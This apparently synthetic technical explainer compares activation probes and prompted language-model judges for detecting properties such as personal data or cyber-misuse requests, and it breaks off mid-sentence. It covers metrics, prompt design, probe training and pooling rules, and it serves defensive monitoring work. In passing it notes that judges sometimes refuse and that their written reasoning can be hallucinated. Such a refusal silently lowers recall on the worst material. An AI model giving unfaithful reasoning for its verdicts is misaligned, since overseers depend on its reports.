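# Activation probes and prompted model judges for detecting properties of text

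## What is being detected, and the two ways to detect it

Companies that run language models often need to know whether the text passing through them has a certain property, such as containing a phone number or asking for help with a cyberattack. A content property is anything of this kind that is either true or false of a given piece of text, and a detector is software that decides which. Companies now do much of this detection with prompted judges and activation probes. A prompted judge is a language model that receives the text along with a question about it and answers the question. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing the text, rather than the text itself.

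Both methods are in commercial use. In *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes its work for Rakuten, a Japanese internet group. Goodfire calls prompted judges common industry practice and reports that Rakuten now runs probes on messages to its AI agents. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that contributed to the probes protecting Gemini against cyber misuse.

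### One message, two detectors

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support assistant, "This is Maria Keller, my parcel never came, call me on 555-0142." The content property is "contains personal data", and the message includes two pieces of such data, a name and a phone number.

A language model first splits this message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers. "Maria" may be a single token, while the phone number will be several. The model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The vector at one token after one layer is an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers. By the middle layers, the vector at "Keller" reflects both the token and the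 words before it, so it can encode that this is somebody's surname. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

To build a judge, the operator wraps the message in a prompt. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) placed each passage before an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" to a question, such as whether the passage contained violence. For Keller's message, the question would be whether it contains personal data, and a competent judge would give "Yes" the highest logit. The operator can take that word as the verdict, as Kramár and colleagues did with their judges, or subtract the "No" logit from the "Yes" logit to get the answer margin. The margin is more useful than the word alone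 because it also indicates the degree of confidence, with a margin of 6 being a more confident yes than a margin of 1.

A probe instead uses vectors saved from one chosen layer as the model processes the message with no question attached. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector *x* by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get the score *w·x + b*. A squashing function can then turn the score into an estimate between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets the weights and leaves the language model unchanged. Goodfire's probes label every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these, so "Keller" and the digits get separate labels.

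Other probes give one verdict for the whole text, so their designer must choose how to combine the vectors. A bad choice can make the probe miss a detail as small as a phone number. *Speculative Probing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid personal data in half of a set of documents up to 2,048 tokens long. A probe that received a single pooled vector per document reached 72% accuracy, and two detectors that kept track of position reached 100%, though the test set had only 100 documents.

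The 4,096 numbers mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that converts them into a longer list of features, few of which are active on any one token. Goodfire's SAE had 32,768 features. Ideally, each feature tracks something a person could name, such as surnames or the digits of a phone number. An SAE probe takes these features as input instead of the raw activations.

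Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that when a judge must choose between two answer tokens, its margin is a weighted sum of an activation, as a probe's score is. The judge uses the activation after the last layer, which the question in the prompt shapes. Its weights come from the model's general training, while the probe's come from labelled examples of the one property being detected.

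### Counting errors on ten messages

One message can't show how good a detector is, so here are ten invented messages, half of them containing personal data, with made-up scores from a probe and a judge. A detector flags a text that scores above its threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for this probe and 0 for this judge, because the judge answers "Yes" whenever its margin is positive.

| Message | Personal data? | Probe score | Judge's margin |
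|---|---|---|---|
| This is Maria Keller, call me on 555-0142 | yes | 0.97 | +6.1 |
| Write to m.keller@example.com | yes | 0.92 | +5.8 |
| Send it to 14 Alder Lane, Dublin | yes | 0.81 | +5.2 |
| Tell Tom Okafor I rang | yes | 0.46 | +4.9 |
| My cell is five five five, oh one seven three | yes | 0.31 | +4.4 |
| Order 5550142 has not arrived | no | 0.74 | +3.9 |
| Do you ship to Dublin? | no | 0.22 | +2.6 |
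| The kettle I bought is broken | no | 0.12 | +1.9 |
| I want a refund | no | 0.08 | +1.5 |
| When do you open? | no | 0.04 | +1.2 |

The probe flags four messages. It misses Tom Okafor and the spelled-out number, and it wrongly flags the order number. Recall is the share of positives that a detector flags, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 3 of 4, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the detector flags, here 1 of 5, or 20%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 7 of 10, or 70%.

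Precision depends on how common positives are. If only one message in a hundred held personal data, the same 60% recall and 20% false positive rate would produce 60 correct flags and 1,980 false ones in 10,000 messages, a precision of about 3%. A precision or F1 figure from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to performance on live traffic, where most messages may be harmless.

Lowering the probe's threshold to 0.25 leaves its scores unchanged but catches both of the messages it missed. It raises no new false alarms, so recall rises to 100% and accuracy to 90%.

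AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The examples in the table form 25 positive-negative pairs, and the probe scores the positive higher in 23 of them, for an AUROC of 0.92.

The judge orders all 25 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. But all its margins are above zero, so it answers "Yes" to all ten texts and its accuracy is only 50%. Its F1 is 67%, the same as the probe's at the original threshold, even though the probe misses two people's details and the judge flags a customer for asking when the shop opens. With a threshold of 4, the judge would classify all ten texts correctly.

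Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, which half of them did. The model answered "Yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, but its answer margin had an AUROC of 0.887. Shifting the threshold by an amount fitted on other problems raised accuracy to 81%.

AUROC can mislead in the other direction too, because it gives weight to false positive rates that no operator would accept. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for detecting conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. By AUROC, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model detector caught 55%. *Cost-Effective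 Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic) addressed this problem by measuring the area only between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

A threshold that works on one set of texts may fail on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) set his probes' thresholds to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one public collection. With the same thresholds, the probes caught between 19% and 34% of those in a second collection. A useful report of a detector therefore gives its AUROC, its recall at an acceptable false positive rate, and the data used to choose its threshold.

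### Which probe, which judge

"Probe versus judge" sounds like one comparison. It covers at least four arrangements, two for each side:

1. A probe on the model already serving the user. McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B on the assumption that it was answering users anyway, which makes its activations available at no extra cost.
2. A probe on a sidecar model, a smaller model that runs beside the main one only to supply activations. Goodfire used Llama 3.1 8B in this way. A sidecar suits an operator who rents the main model and cannot see inside it, but it needs computation of its own.
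3. The same model prompted as judge. The model whose activations the probe reads also answers the question in words.
4. A larger model prompted as judge, usually a commercial one that the operator pays for by the token.

Whether a probe outperforms a prompted judge can depend on which judge it is compared with. Goodfire's SAE probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 96% at detecting personal data, while the same model reached 51% when prompted. This fits the finding of Villuri and colleagues that a model's activations can hold information that its answer doesn't express. The gap mostly disappeared against stronger commercial judges, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, and there Goodfire's argument for the probe was its lower price.

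McKenzie and colleagues got a different ordering. On average AUROC, their probe on Llama-3.3-70B beat prompted models of 8 and 12 billion parameters but did worse than prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The study can therefore support either "probes beat judges" or the reverse, so either claim needs to specify which model was probed and which was the judge.

Comparisons between probing and prompting the same model also give mixed results. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), five models answered yes-or-no questions about code security at close to chance, with accuracies of 0.49 to 0.52, while probes on those models scored 0.72 to 0.77. The test code came from the same distribution as the probes' training data, which favours the probes. The models and the content property also differ from those McKenzie and colleagues studied, so the two results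 do not contradict each other.

An alternative to both methods is a fine-tuned classifier, a language model whose weights have been changed by training on labelled examples of the task. Anyone with enough labels to train a probe could fine-tune a classifier instead, and it is often the stronger option. A paper that compares a probe only with a prompted judge therefore omits the method most likely to outperform the probe. Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a model considerably smaller than its sidecar. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe's recall when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and exceeded it when covering half of them was enough. Tillman and Mossing left fine-tuning out of their experiments, but they mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on more data, did as well as their best method or slightly better. Cunningham and colleagues used probes on a large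 Claude model to detect requests about biological weapons. The better probes ranked between the second- and third-smallest of four smaller fine-tuned classifiers in performance.

A weak baseline also makes a probe look better than it is. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) examines how sensitive a model is to misleading shortcuts in physics problems, which is a property of the model rather than of a text. The probe easily beat a prompted judge, whose AUROC of 0.480 was slightly worse than guessing. But a simple predictor fitted to the model's output uncertainty reached 0.727, only 0.033 behind the probe. The 95% interval on that difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the probe's lead could easily be noise. The comparison with this predictor is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to obtain access to activations.

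### What each one needs

Tillman and Mossing describe the basic trade-off as one between labelled examples and computation. A judge needs only a written question, not labelled examples, but a model has to process every message again with the question attached, in addition to the work the assistant does to reply. A probe on the serving model reuses vectors the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. But it needs labelled examples, and it needs access to activations, which most people who rent a model through an API don't have.

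A probe can be trained on synthetic data or on few labelled examples. Goodfire could not train on real customers' personal data, so it used invented messages, and McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write theirs. Tsatsos trained his probes on 450 prompts. A judge can run without labelled data, but measuring its recall or finding out that its threshold is wrong requires labelled messages. Tillman and Mossing also tested a hybrid, the prompted probe, which reads a model's activations after the model receives the judge's question. It needs both labels and extra computation, though in their tests it needed fewer labels than other probes.

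A judge is also easier to update than a probe when the definition of the target property changes. If the shop later decides that passport numbers count as personal data, it can add a few words to the judge's prompt. To update the probe, it needs to collect new labelled examples and train again. After that training, running one more probe on the same activations takes almost no extra compute, according to Goodfire.

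## Setting up a prompted judge

With no labelled examples to learn from, a prompted judge has only its prompt and whatever the model picked up in general training, so most of the work of setting one up goes into the wording. Here is a full prompt for the shop's support assistant, with Maria Keller's message in place:

> Decide whether the customer message below contains personal data. Answer with one word, Yes or No.
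>
> Personal data means a detail that identifies a private person or would let a stranger contact them: a full name, a street address, an email address or a phone number. A phone number counts even if the customer spells it out in words.
>
> Answer Yes if the message contains at least one such detail, whether it belongs to the customer or to somebody else. Answer No if it contains only order numbers, product names, towns or the shop's own contact details.
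>
> Here are four examples. "Ring my sister on 555-0199": Yes. "Order 5550199 is late": No. "My name is Aisha Rahman": Yes. "Is your Cork branch open?": No.
>
> MESSAGE BEGINS
>
> This is Maria Keller, my parcel never came, call me on 555-0142.
>
> MESSAGE ENDS
>
> Does the message contain personal data? Answer Yes or No.

The prompt contains, in this order, an instruction, definitions, criteria for each verdict, and examples. This layout follows OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model, to apply whatever policy an operator writes.

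### The definition

The shortest prompt would only name the property. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a longer definition. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, then gave several models increasing amounts of Bluesky's moderation policy. With only a short description of each label, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. The sentence about order numbers and towns in the prompt above is a rule of this kind.

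With the complete policy, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 on a random sample of 1,000 posts, with 55% precision and 67% recall. Bluesky's own moderation system had an F1 of 0.22, because it caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. These figures are rough because only 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe.

OpenAI suggests writing policies of 400 to 600 tokens, based on what it calls early testing, and considers the output still reasonable for policies of around 10,000 tokens. It also advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

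Conflicting rules are hard for current models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on identifying exactly which rules in a written policy a conversation violated. The best model, GPT-5.5, was fully correct in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. That fell to 35.3% when some rules waived or tightened others, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts that couldn't have been in the model's training data.

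This scoring is harsh, though, because the policies average about 20 rules each. If errors on different rules were independent, a judge that got about 97% of individual rules right would get only 54% of 20-rule policies completely right. An operator with one property to detect has a much easier problem. OpenAI reports that putting additional policies in one prompt lowers accuracy by a small but meaningful amount, so an operator with several properties can instead ask about each separately, at extra cost.

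### Where the question goes

The example prompt puts the question before and after the message. Language models process text from left to right, so the activations at "Keller" can depend on the question only if the question comes first. Repeating it afterwards puts it right before the model's answer.

Tillman and Mossing compared this arrangement with asking only after the text, and found that asking only afterwards worked almost as well. Asking afterwards also lets several questions share the computation spent on the text. But they tested prompted probes, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about a judge's own answers. McKenzie and colleagues tried four templates for their judges, one of which put the task after the conversation. They chose that one for Gemma-3-1B and templates that put the instructions first for their five other models.

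The prompt should mark where the text begins and ends, wherever the question goes, because customers write questions and instructions too. Conversations with an assistant need more care. Tillman and Mossing first converted them to plain text with the speakers' names written out, so that the model would read them as a quoted passage instead of a chat to continue.

### What the judge returns

A yes-or-no label is enough to block a message or send it to a human reviewer. An operator who wants to know the kind of problem can ask for a category instead. The prompt for *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a model fine-tuned for content safety, lists short codes such as "pp" for personal privacy and "sec" for safe, and has a slot for the operator's own policy.

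OpenAI also gives a fuller format, in which the model returns the verdict, the rule, a confidence and a brief rationale. The confidence is a word the model writes, such as "high", and it may not agree with the answer margin.

To remove personal data from a message, a program must know where the data is. The usual method is to have the judge copy each detail exactly, for example "Maria Keller" and "555-0142", and have the program search the message for those strings. The search fails if the judge rewrites the number as "5550142", so the program should check that every returned string occurs in the message.

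### Reading the verdict

There are three common ways to get a verdict from the model. The calculations below all apply to Keller's message, but the numbers are invented.

The simplest method is to let the model write its answer and have a program look for "Yes" or "No". Here the program finds "Yes" and flags the message. This works with any model, including one available only through an API, but it gives no threshold to adjust. The program also needs a rule for replies that contain neither word, such as "The message includes a phone number".

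The answer margin *m* is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" at the point where the answer would begin, so the model doesn't have to write a reply. If "Yes" has a logit of 21.3 and "No" has 15.2, *m* is 6.1. The function 1/(1 + e^−m) converts this to 0.998, the probability of "Yes" if those were the only two possible answers. The program has to look up the right tokens, since "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space before it are often three different tokens.

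McKenzie and colleagues used the third way because their judges often refused to answer. They wrote two possible continuations themselves, one for each verdict, and measured how likely the model was to produce each. For Keller's message these might be "The message contains personal data" and "The message lacks personal data". The log-likelihood of a continuation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Suppose the two sums are −2.3 and −6.8. A softmax then gives the first continuation a score of

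e^−2.3 / (e^−2.3 + e^−6.8) = 0.989.

Every extra token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, so the two continuations should be about equally long. Otherwise the shorter one has an advantage unrelated to the message.

When each continuation is a single token, this method and the answer margin give the same score. The margin therefore also works when the model would most likely have begun with an apology, because "Yes" and "No" still have logits to compare. However, both methods return a score even when the model was very unlikely to give either answer. Log-likelihoods of −30 and −31 produce a score of 0.73, which looks like a mild yes, though the model was almost certain to write something else. The raw likelihoods are worth logging so that these cases can be identified. Both methods also need token scores, which not every commercial API provides.

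### Examples and alternative wordings

Worked examples in the prompt are less useful than one might expect. Majumdar and colleagues gave models past moderation decisions instead of written rules, choosing the examples at random, for being typical, or for their relevance to the post. The best version reached an F1 of 0.59, against 0.60 for the written policy. It took about three times as much money and time on commercial models, and over six times as long on open ones. Tillman and Mossing also saw no benefit from examples. OpenAI recommends using examples only to supplement the definition, and suggests four to six short ones near the boundary, covering both verdicts.

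Evidence on how much a judge's prompt wording matters is mixed. McKenzie et al. found that the choice among their four templates could change a judge's AUROC greatly, especially for smaller models. Kramár et al. tried eight alternatives to a detection prompt that colleagues had given them and saw no significant improvement. Some of the alternatives were much simpler, and some added instructions aimed at mistakes that existing classifiers had made. None reduced both false positives and false negatives. Instead, they traded one kind of error for the other at a roughly constant rate.

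Rewording the Gemini prompt had about the same effect as moving a threshold, which an operator who reads the margin can do without rewriting the prompt. A rewording that changes AUROC does something that moving the threshold cannot. The Gemini models were probably less sensitive to wording than a model with a billion parameters. The original prompt may also have left little room for improvement, and Kramár and colleagues take their result as evidence that it was already reasonably optimised.

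A carelessly prompted judge, like any weak baseline, can make a probe look better than it is. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into their judge's prompts and say they probably underestimated its performance. McKenzie and colleagues optimised their prompts heavily and give this as one reason their probes had more trouble beating the judge.

### Judges that reason over a written policy

A judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, as gpt-oss-safeguard does. This model falls between a prompted judge and a fine-tuned classifier, because OpenAI trained it to apply written policies in general, but the operator supplies only a policy and needs no labelled examples. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares it with gpt-oss, the general model it is based on, and with two larger reasoning models.

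| Model | All policies right (internal test) | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The extra training added 14 points on the internal test, where the prompt holds several policies and the model must get every one right, but less than 3 points on the two public sets. OpenAI reported these figures for its own models, and it concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for nuanced subjects where labels are scarce and speed matters less.

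The table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because gpt-oss reasons too. *AdaGuard* (2026) comes closer by testing the same small models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made almost no difference to F1 on easy inputs but helped substantially on hard ones, though only after the models had been trained for the task. A version that learned when to reason did so on 37% of policies and was as accurate as one that always reasoned.

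*SingGuard* (2026) uses a confidence threshold to make that choice. The model first gives a quick verdict of safe or unsafe, and the system accepts it if the confidence is high enough. Otherwise the model reasons through the policy and answers again.

The judge's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. It can still help an operator find unclear rules. Majumdar and colleagues had two models cite the rules behind their verdicts, and the citations differed most on posts where the verdicts differed. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the model that chose "rude" tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while the other tended to cite the exceptions. An operator would want to rewrite that part of the policy.

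Some models marketed for content safety won't follow a new policy. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard on a fixed list of harms. In the Bluesky tests, it had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. It still scored lower than the general model when given the full policy.

### Recognising a faulty judge

Refusals are the most dangerous fault, because they tend to fall on the texts the operator most wants to catch. A program that treats everything except "Yes" as "No" will record each refusal as a harmless message, which lowers recall on the worst material without producing an error message. The operator can detect the problem by counting the replies that contain neither word, and can avoid it by reading the margin or comparing continuations.

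The same count includes answers in the wrong format, such as a full sentence where the program expects one word. OpenAI advises stating the format near both the top and the bottom of the policy. A reasoning judge may fail to give a verdict only because it ran out of tokens first, so OpenAI advises against a tight limit on output.

If nearly all the verdicts are the same but the margins still rank the texts well, a new threshold is enough. This was the case for the model from Villuri and colleagues that answered "Yes" every time. If the margins don't rank the texts well, the definition is probably not detailed enough or the model isn't using it. To test whether the model is using it, one can delete the rule that a text violates and run the judge again. A text that broke only that rule should now pass. If it doesn't, the verdict came from the model's general idea of what is unsafe. *LPG* (2026)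 describes a judge that returns the number of each violated rule along with its verdict, which makes this test easy to run.

A judge's preference for one position can look like a preference for one label. McKenzie and colleagues tried a template with two lettered options in which "high-stakes" was always A, though they did not choose it for any of their six models. A model that favoured A would have flagged too many texts, and its answers would not have shown why. Running the same texts again with the letters swapped shows whether the model favours the position or the label. Shuffling the rules in a long policy tests for the same position bias.

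To measure a judge's sensitivity to wording, the operator can run one labelled set through two paraphrases of the prompt, count the verdicts that change, and compare that count with the number of positives. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of verdicts stayed the same when they varied how much of the policy the prompt included. At that rate, 40 to 50 verdicts would change in a sample of 1,000 posts, while their random sample contained only 27 unsafe posts.

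## Training a probe on activations

A probe has no prompt, so its labelled examples have to define the property. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect texts with and without the property, and label them.
2. Run the frozen model on each text.
3. Save the activations from one or more layers.
4. Fit a small classifier that predicts the labels from the activations.
5. Set the threshold on labelled texts that played no part in the fitting.

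### Collecting the examples

Many operators have few real examples, so they ask a language model to write some. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when asked directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, relied too much on particular words. A probe trained on such messages could learn to detect those words instead of the stakes. So they had GPT-4o first invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then write messages for each in varied languages, lengths and tones.

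GPT-4o also rated every message's stakes from 1 to 10, along with its own confidence. The researchers dropped messages with middling stakes (4 to 7) or a confidence below 8. They then fitted a classifier that used only word counts, and removed messages whose stakes it could predict from words such as "minor" or "trivial". About 8,000 messages remained.

The filtering didn't remove every shortcut. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted "emergency". One way to check for shortcuts is to train a word-counting classifier on the same data and compare it with the probe on new texts. If the two do equally well, the activations add nothing beyond word counts. Here the word-counting classifier did much worse.

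The negatives should include texts that resemble the positives but lack the property. Kramár and colleagues call these hard negatives, and theirs include requests to explain how a past security breach worked. For the shop, "Order 5550142 has not arrived" would be one.

Labels can come from a model too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic trained to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe's training labels were scores from a fine-tuned classifier, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. A probe trained this way learns to reproduce the labelling model's judgements, including its mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this risk in using GPT-4o's labels, though their own annotations of a subset mostly matched those labels.

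### Saving the activations

The texts run through the model should have the same format as the inputs it will receive in use. Tillman and Mossing used a chat model, so they put bare passages inside a chat message before recording activations.

Activations take up far more space than text. At two bytes per number, the activation for one token at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8 kilobytes. For 8,000 messages of 100 tokens each, the activations from one layer take 6.6 gigabytes, and those from all 32 layers take about 210 gigabytes.

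Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, because this lets them try new probe designs without running the large model again. Cunningham and colleagues instead recommend recomputing activations during training, because moving saved ones in and out of storage took them longer than generating them again. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to their probes using one layer, while the Anthropic probe from Cunningham and colleagues uses all of them. For a first probe on one layer, saving is simpler. McKenzie and colleagues kept 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations in cloud storage for less than $10 a month.

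### Fitting the weights

Training a linear probe means finding the weights *w* and the constant *b* in its score, *z = w·x + b*, that minimise the average cross-entropy loss over the examples:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The label *y* is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and *p* = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the probe's probability. For a message that contains personal data, the loss is 0.11 if the probe gives a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 if it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The derivative of the loss with respect to *w* is (*p* − *y*)*x*. Each training step therefore moves the weights towards the activations of positives that scored too low and away from those of negatives that scored too high. This method is called logistic regression.

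A probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights. With only a few hundred examples, many choices of weights will separate the training data perfectly, and some of them will depend on coincidences. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Tillman and Mossing trained their probes with the logistic regression in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, where smaller values of a parameter called *C* make the penalty stronger. The best value for raw activations was 0.001, which makes the penalty a thousand times stronger than the library's default.

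Poor training settings can make a linear probe much less accurate. Kramár and colleagues trained one on a dozen public classification tasks and got a median AUROC of 0.814. Earlier researchers had reached 0.944 with ordinary logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. The same problem may have affected their linear probes for detecting cyberattacks, so their comparisons between linear and larger probes warrant some caution.

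### Setting the threshold

The operator sets the threshold on held-out texts, because a probe usually performs better on its training data than on new text. One method is to fix the false positive rate in advance. Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold that would lead to refusals in 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A rate this low requires many harmless texts, because with only 1,000 the threshold would depend on the one or two that scored highest.

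Another method is to weight each kind of error by how serious it is. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates, in which false positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on hard negatives 2. They had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, but with that weight the design they eventually selected missed 17% of short attacks and flagged 0.2% of ordinary traffic. With a weight of 5, it missed 9% and flagged 0.7%.

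### Which layer to use

The best single layer to probe is usually somewhere between the early and last layers, because early layers have combined little information from different tokens and the last layers are closely involved in predicting the next token. Its position varies. Tillman and Mossing tried evenly spaced layers of GPT-4o and found that about 75% of the way through was roughly optimal. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, 39% of the way through. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through Gemini.

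These studies used different models and properties, so none of their figures is a general rule. McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly, so choosing a layer a few away would have reduced accuracy only slightly. For two smaller models they tested only every fifth layer, which is a reasonable search for most operators.

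Cunningham and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer by joining the activations of all layers into one long vector. Their probe got worse as they used fewer layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the joined vector would have 131,072 numbers. The probe would have one weight for each, so it would need more training data and regularisation.

### From token scores to one verdict

The formula for *z* gives one score per token. Goodfire's training labels also apply to single tokens, so its probes can use these scores directly. Most training sets have one label per text, so a probe trained on them needs a rule for combining the scores.

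Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens contains an address, whose ten adjacent tokens each score +5, while the other 9,990 score −1. A second text has one token at +5, perhaps from an order number that resembles a phone number, and 9,999 at −1. With a threshold of 0, the probe should flag only the text with the address.

In the table, zₜ is the score of token *t* and *T* is the number of tokens. The +5 tokens are somewhere in the middle of each text.

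| Rule | Formula | Ten tokens at +5 | One token at +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | score of token *T* | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | (1/*T*) Σ zₜ | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | max zₜ | +5 | +5 |
| Softmax-weighted, φ = 1 | Σ aₜzₜ, with aₜ = e^(zₜ/φ) / Σₛ e^(zₛ/φ) | +0.73 | −0.77 |
| Softmax-weighted, φ = 5 | the same | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Attention | Σ aₜ(v·xₜ), with aₜ = e^(q·xₜ) / Σₛ e^(q·xₛ) | depends on *q* | depends on *q* |
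| Maximum of rolling means, window 10 | highest mean of 10 consecutive zₜ | +5 | −0.4 |
| MultiMax, one head | max (v·yₜ) | +5 | +5 |

**Last token.** The vector at the last token can contain information from all the earlier tokens, but it may not contain the information relevant to the property. Prompted probes add a question about the property after the text, which makes the vector more likely to contain that information.

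With **mean pooling**, averaging a linear probe's token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation vector. Ten relevant tokens in a text of 10,000 hardly change either average. This could explain why the pooled probe in *Speculative Probing* missed so much personal data.

Taking the **maximum** token score picks up the address, but it also picks up any stray token that scores highly by accident. Such accidents are more likely in longer texts.

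**Softmax weighting** gives high-scoring tokens more weight, and the temperature φ controls how much more. McKenzie and colleagues used φ = 5, which in this example gives almost the same scores as the mean. With φ = 1, the probe classifies both texts correctly, but length still affects the score. If the text with the address were ten times as long, its score would fall to −0.77.

An **attention probe** learns two vectors. *v* scores each token, and *q* determines how much that score counts. In the example, the ten tokens outweigh the rest only if their *q·x* is at least 5.3 higher than that of the other tokens. In a text ten times as long, the gap would have to be 7.6.

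Separate weights let the probe take context into account, but they can also cause errors. In a message shown by McKenzie and colleagues, "jammer" had a high score, but "research" and "purposes" had the highest weights, and the probe wrongly classified the message as low-stakes.

**Maximum of rolling means.** The probe averages the scores in every window of consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average, so a cluster of high scores raises the result more than a single high score does. The window length has to suit the property. If a short phone number takes up three tokens that each score +5, and the tokens around it each score −1, the highest average is +0.8 with a window of 10 tokens but −0.55 with a window of 40, the size McKenzie and colleagues used.

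**MultiMax.** Kramár and colleagues designed this rule for long texts, where softmax weights spread over too many tokens. The probe has several scoring vectors, called heads. Each head takes its highest score anywhere in the text, and the probe adds these up:

score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ)

Here yₜ is the activation after a small neural network transforms it. With several heads, one could respond to surnames and another to digits. A single stray token can still determine a head's maximum, as the table shows.

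The design they selected for further experiments combines attention with rolling means. It takes an attention-weighted average, Σ aₜ(v·yₜ) / Σ aₜ, over each window of 10 tokens and keeps the highest one. Dividing by Σ aₜ normalizes the weights within each window, so text outside the window can't dilute them.

Evidence on the simpler rules is mixed. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, attention, softmax and the mean did best, with little difference between them, while the last token did consistently badly. Tillman and Mossing found that the last token clearly beat the mean, and that taking maxima didn't help with raw activations.

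These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used the same names for different methods. Tillman and Mossing scaled every vector to the same length before averaging. They also took the maximum across tokens separately for each dimension of the vectors, before the probe scored anything, so the result could combine values from many tokens. McKenzie and colleagues took the maximum of the probe's scores.

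The choice of rule for combining token scores also depends on the property being detected. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, which favours rules that use every token. A maximum or a short window suits a phone number better, because it occupies only a few tokens.

### Text that is still being generated

An operator may want to stop a reply partway through, for example if the shop's assistant starts revealing another customer's address. The probe then has to classify the text after every token, even though each training label describes a whole conversation.

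Suppose two conversations begin with the same 50 tokens about a late parcel. In one, the assistant later reveals an address, so the conversation is labelled 1. The other stays harmless and is labelled 0. The model's activations depend only on the tokens so far, so they are identical over the shared beginning, and the probe must give both the same probability *p*. With ordinary cross-entropy loss, the loss on each shared token is −log *p* in the first conversation and −log(1 − *p*) in the second. The sum is lowest at *p* = 0.5, so training pushes the probe towards that probability even though the shared beginning is harmless.

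Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. One is logit smoothing, which replaces each token's score with the average of the last 16:

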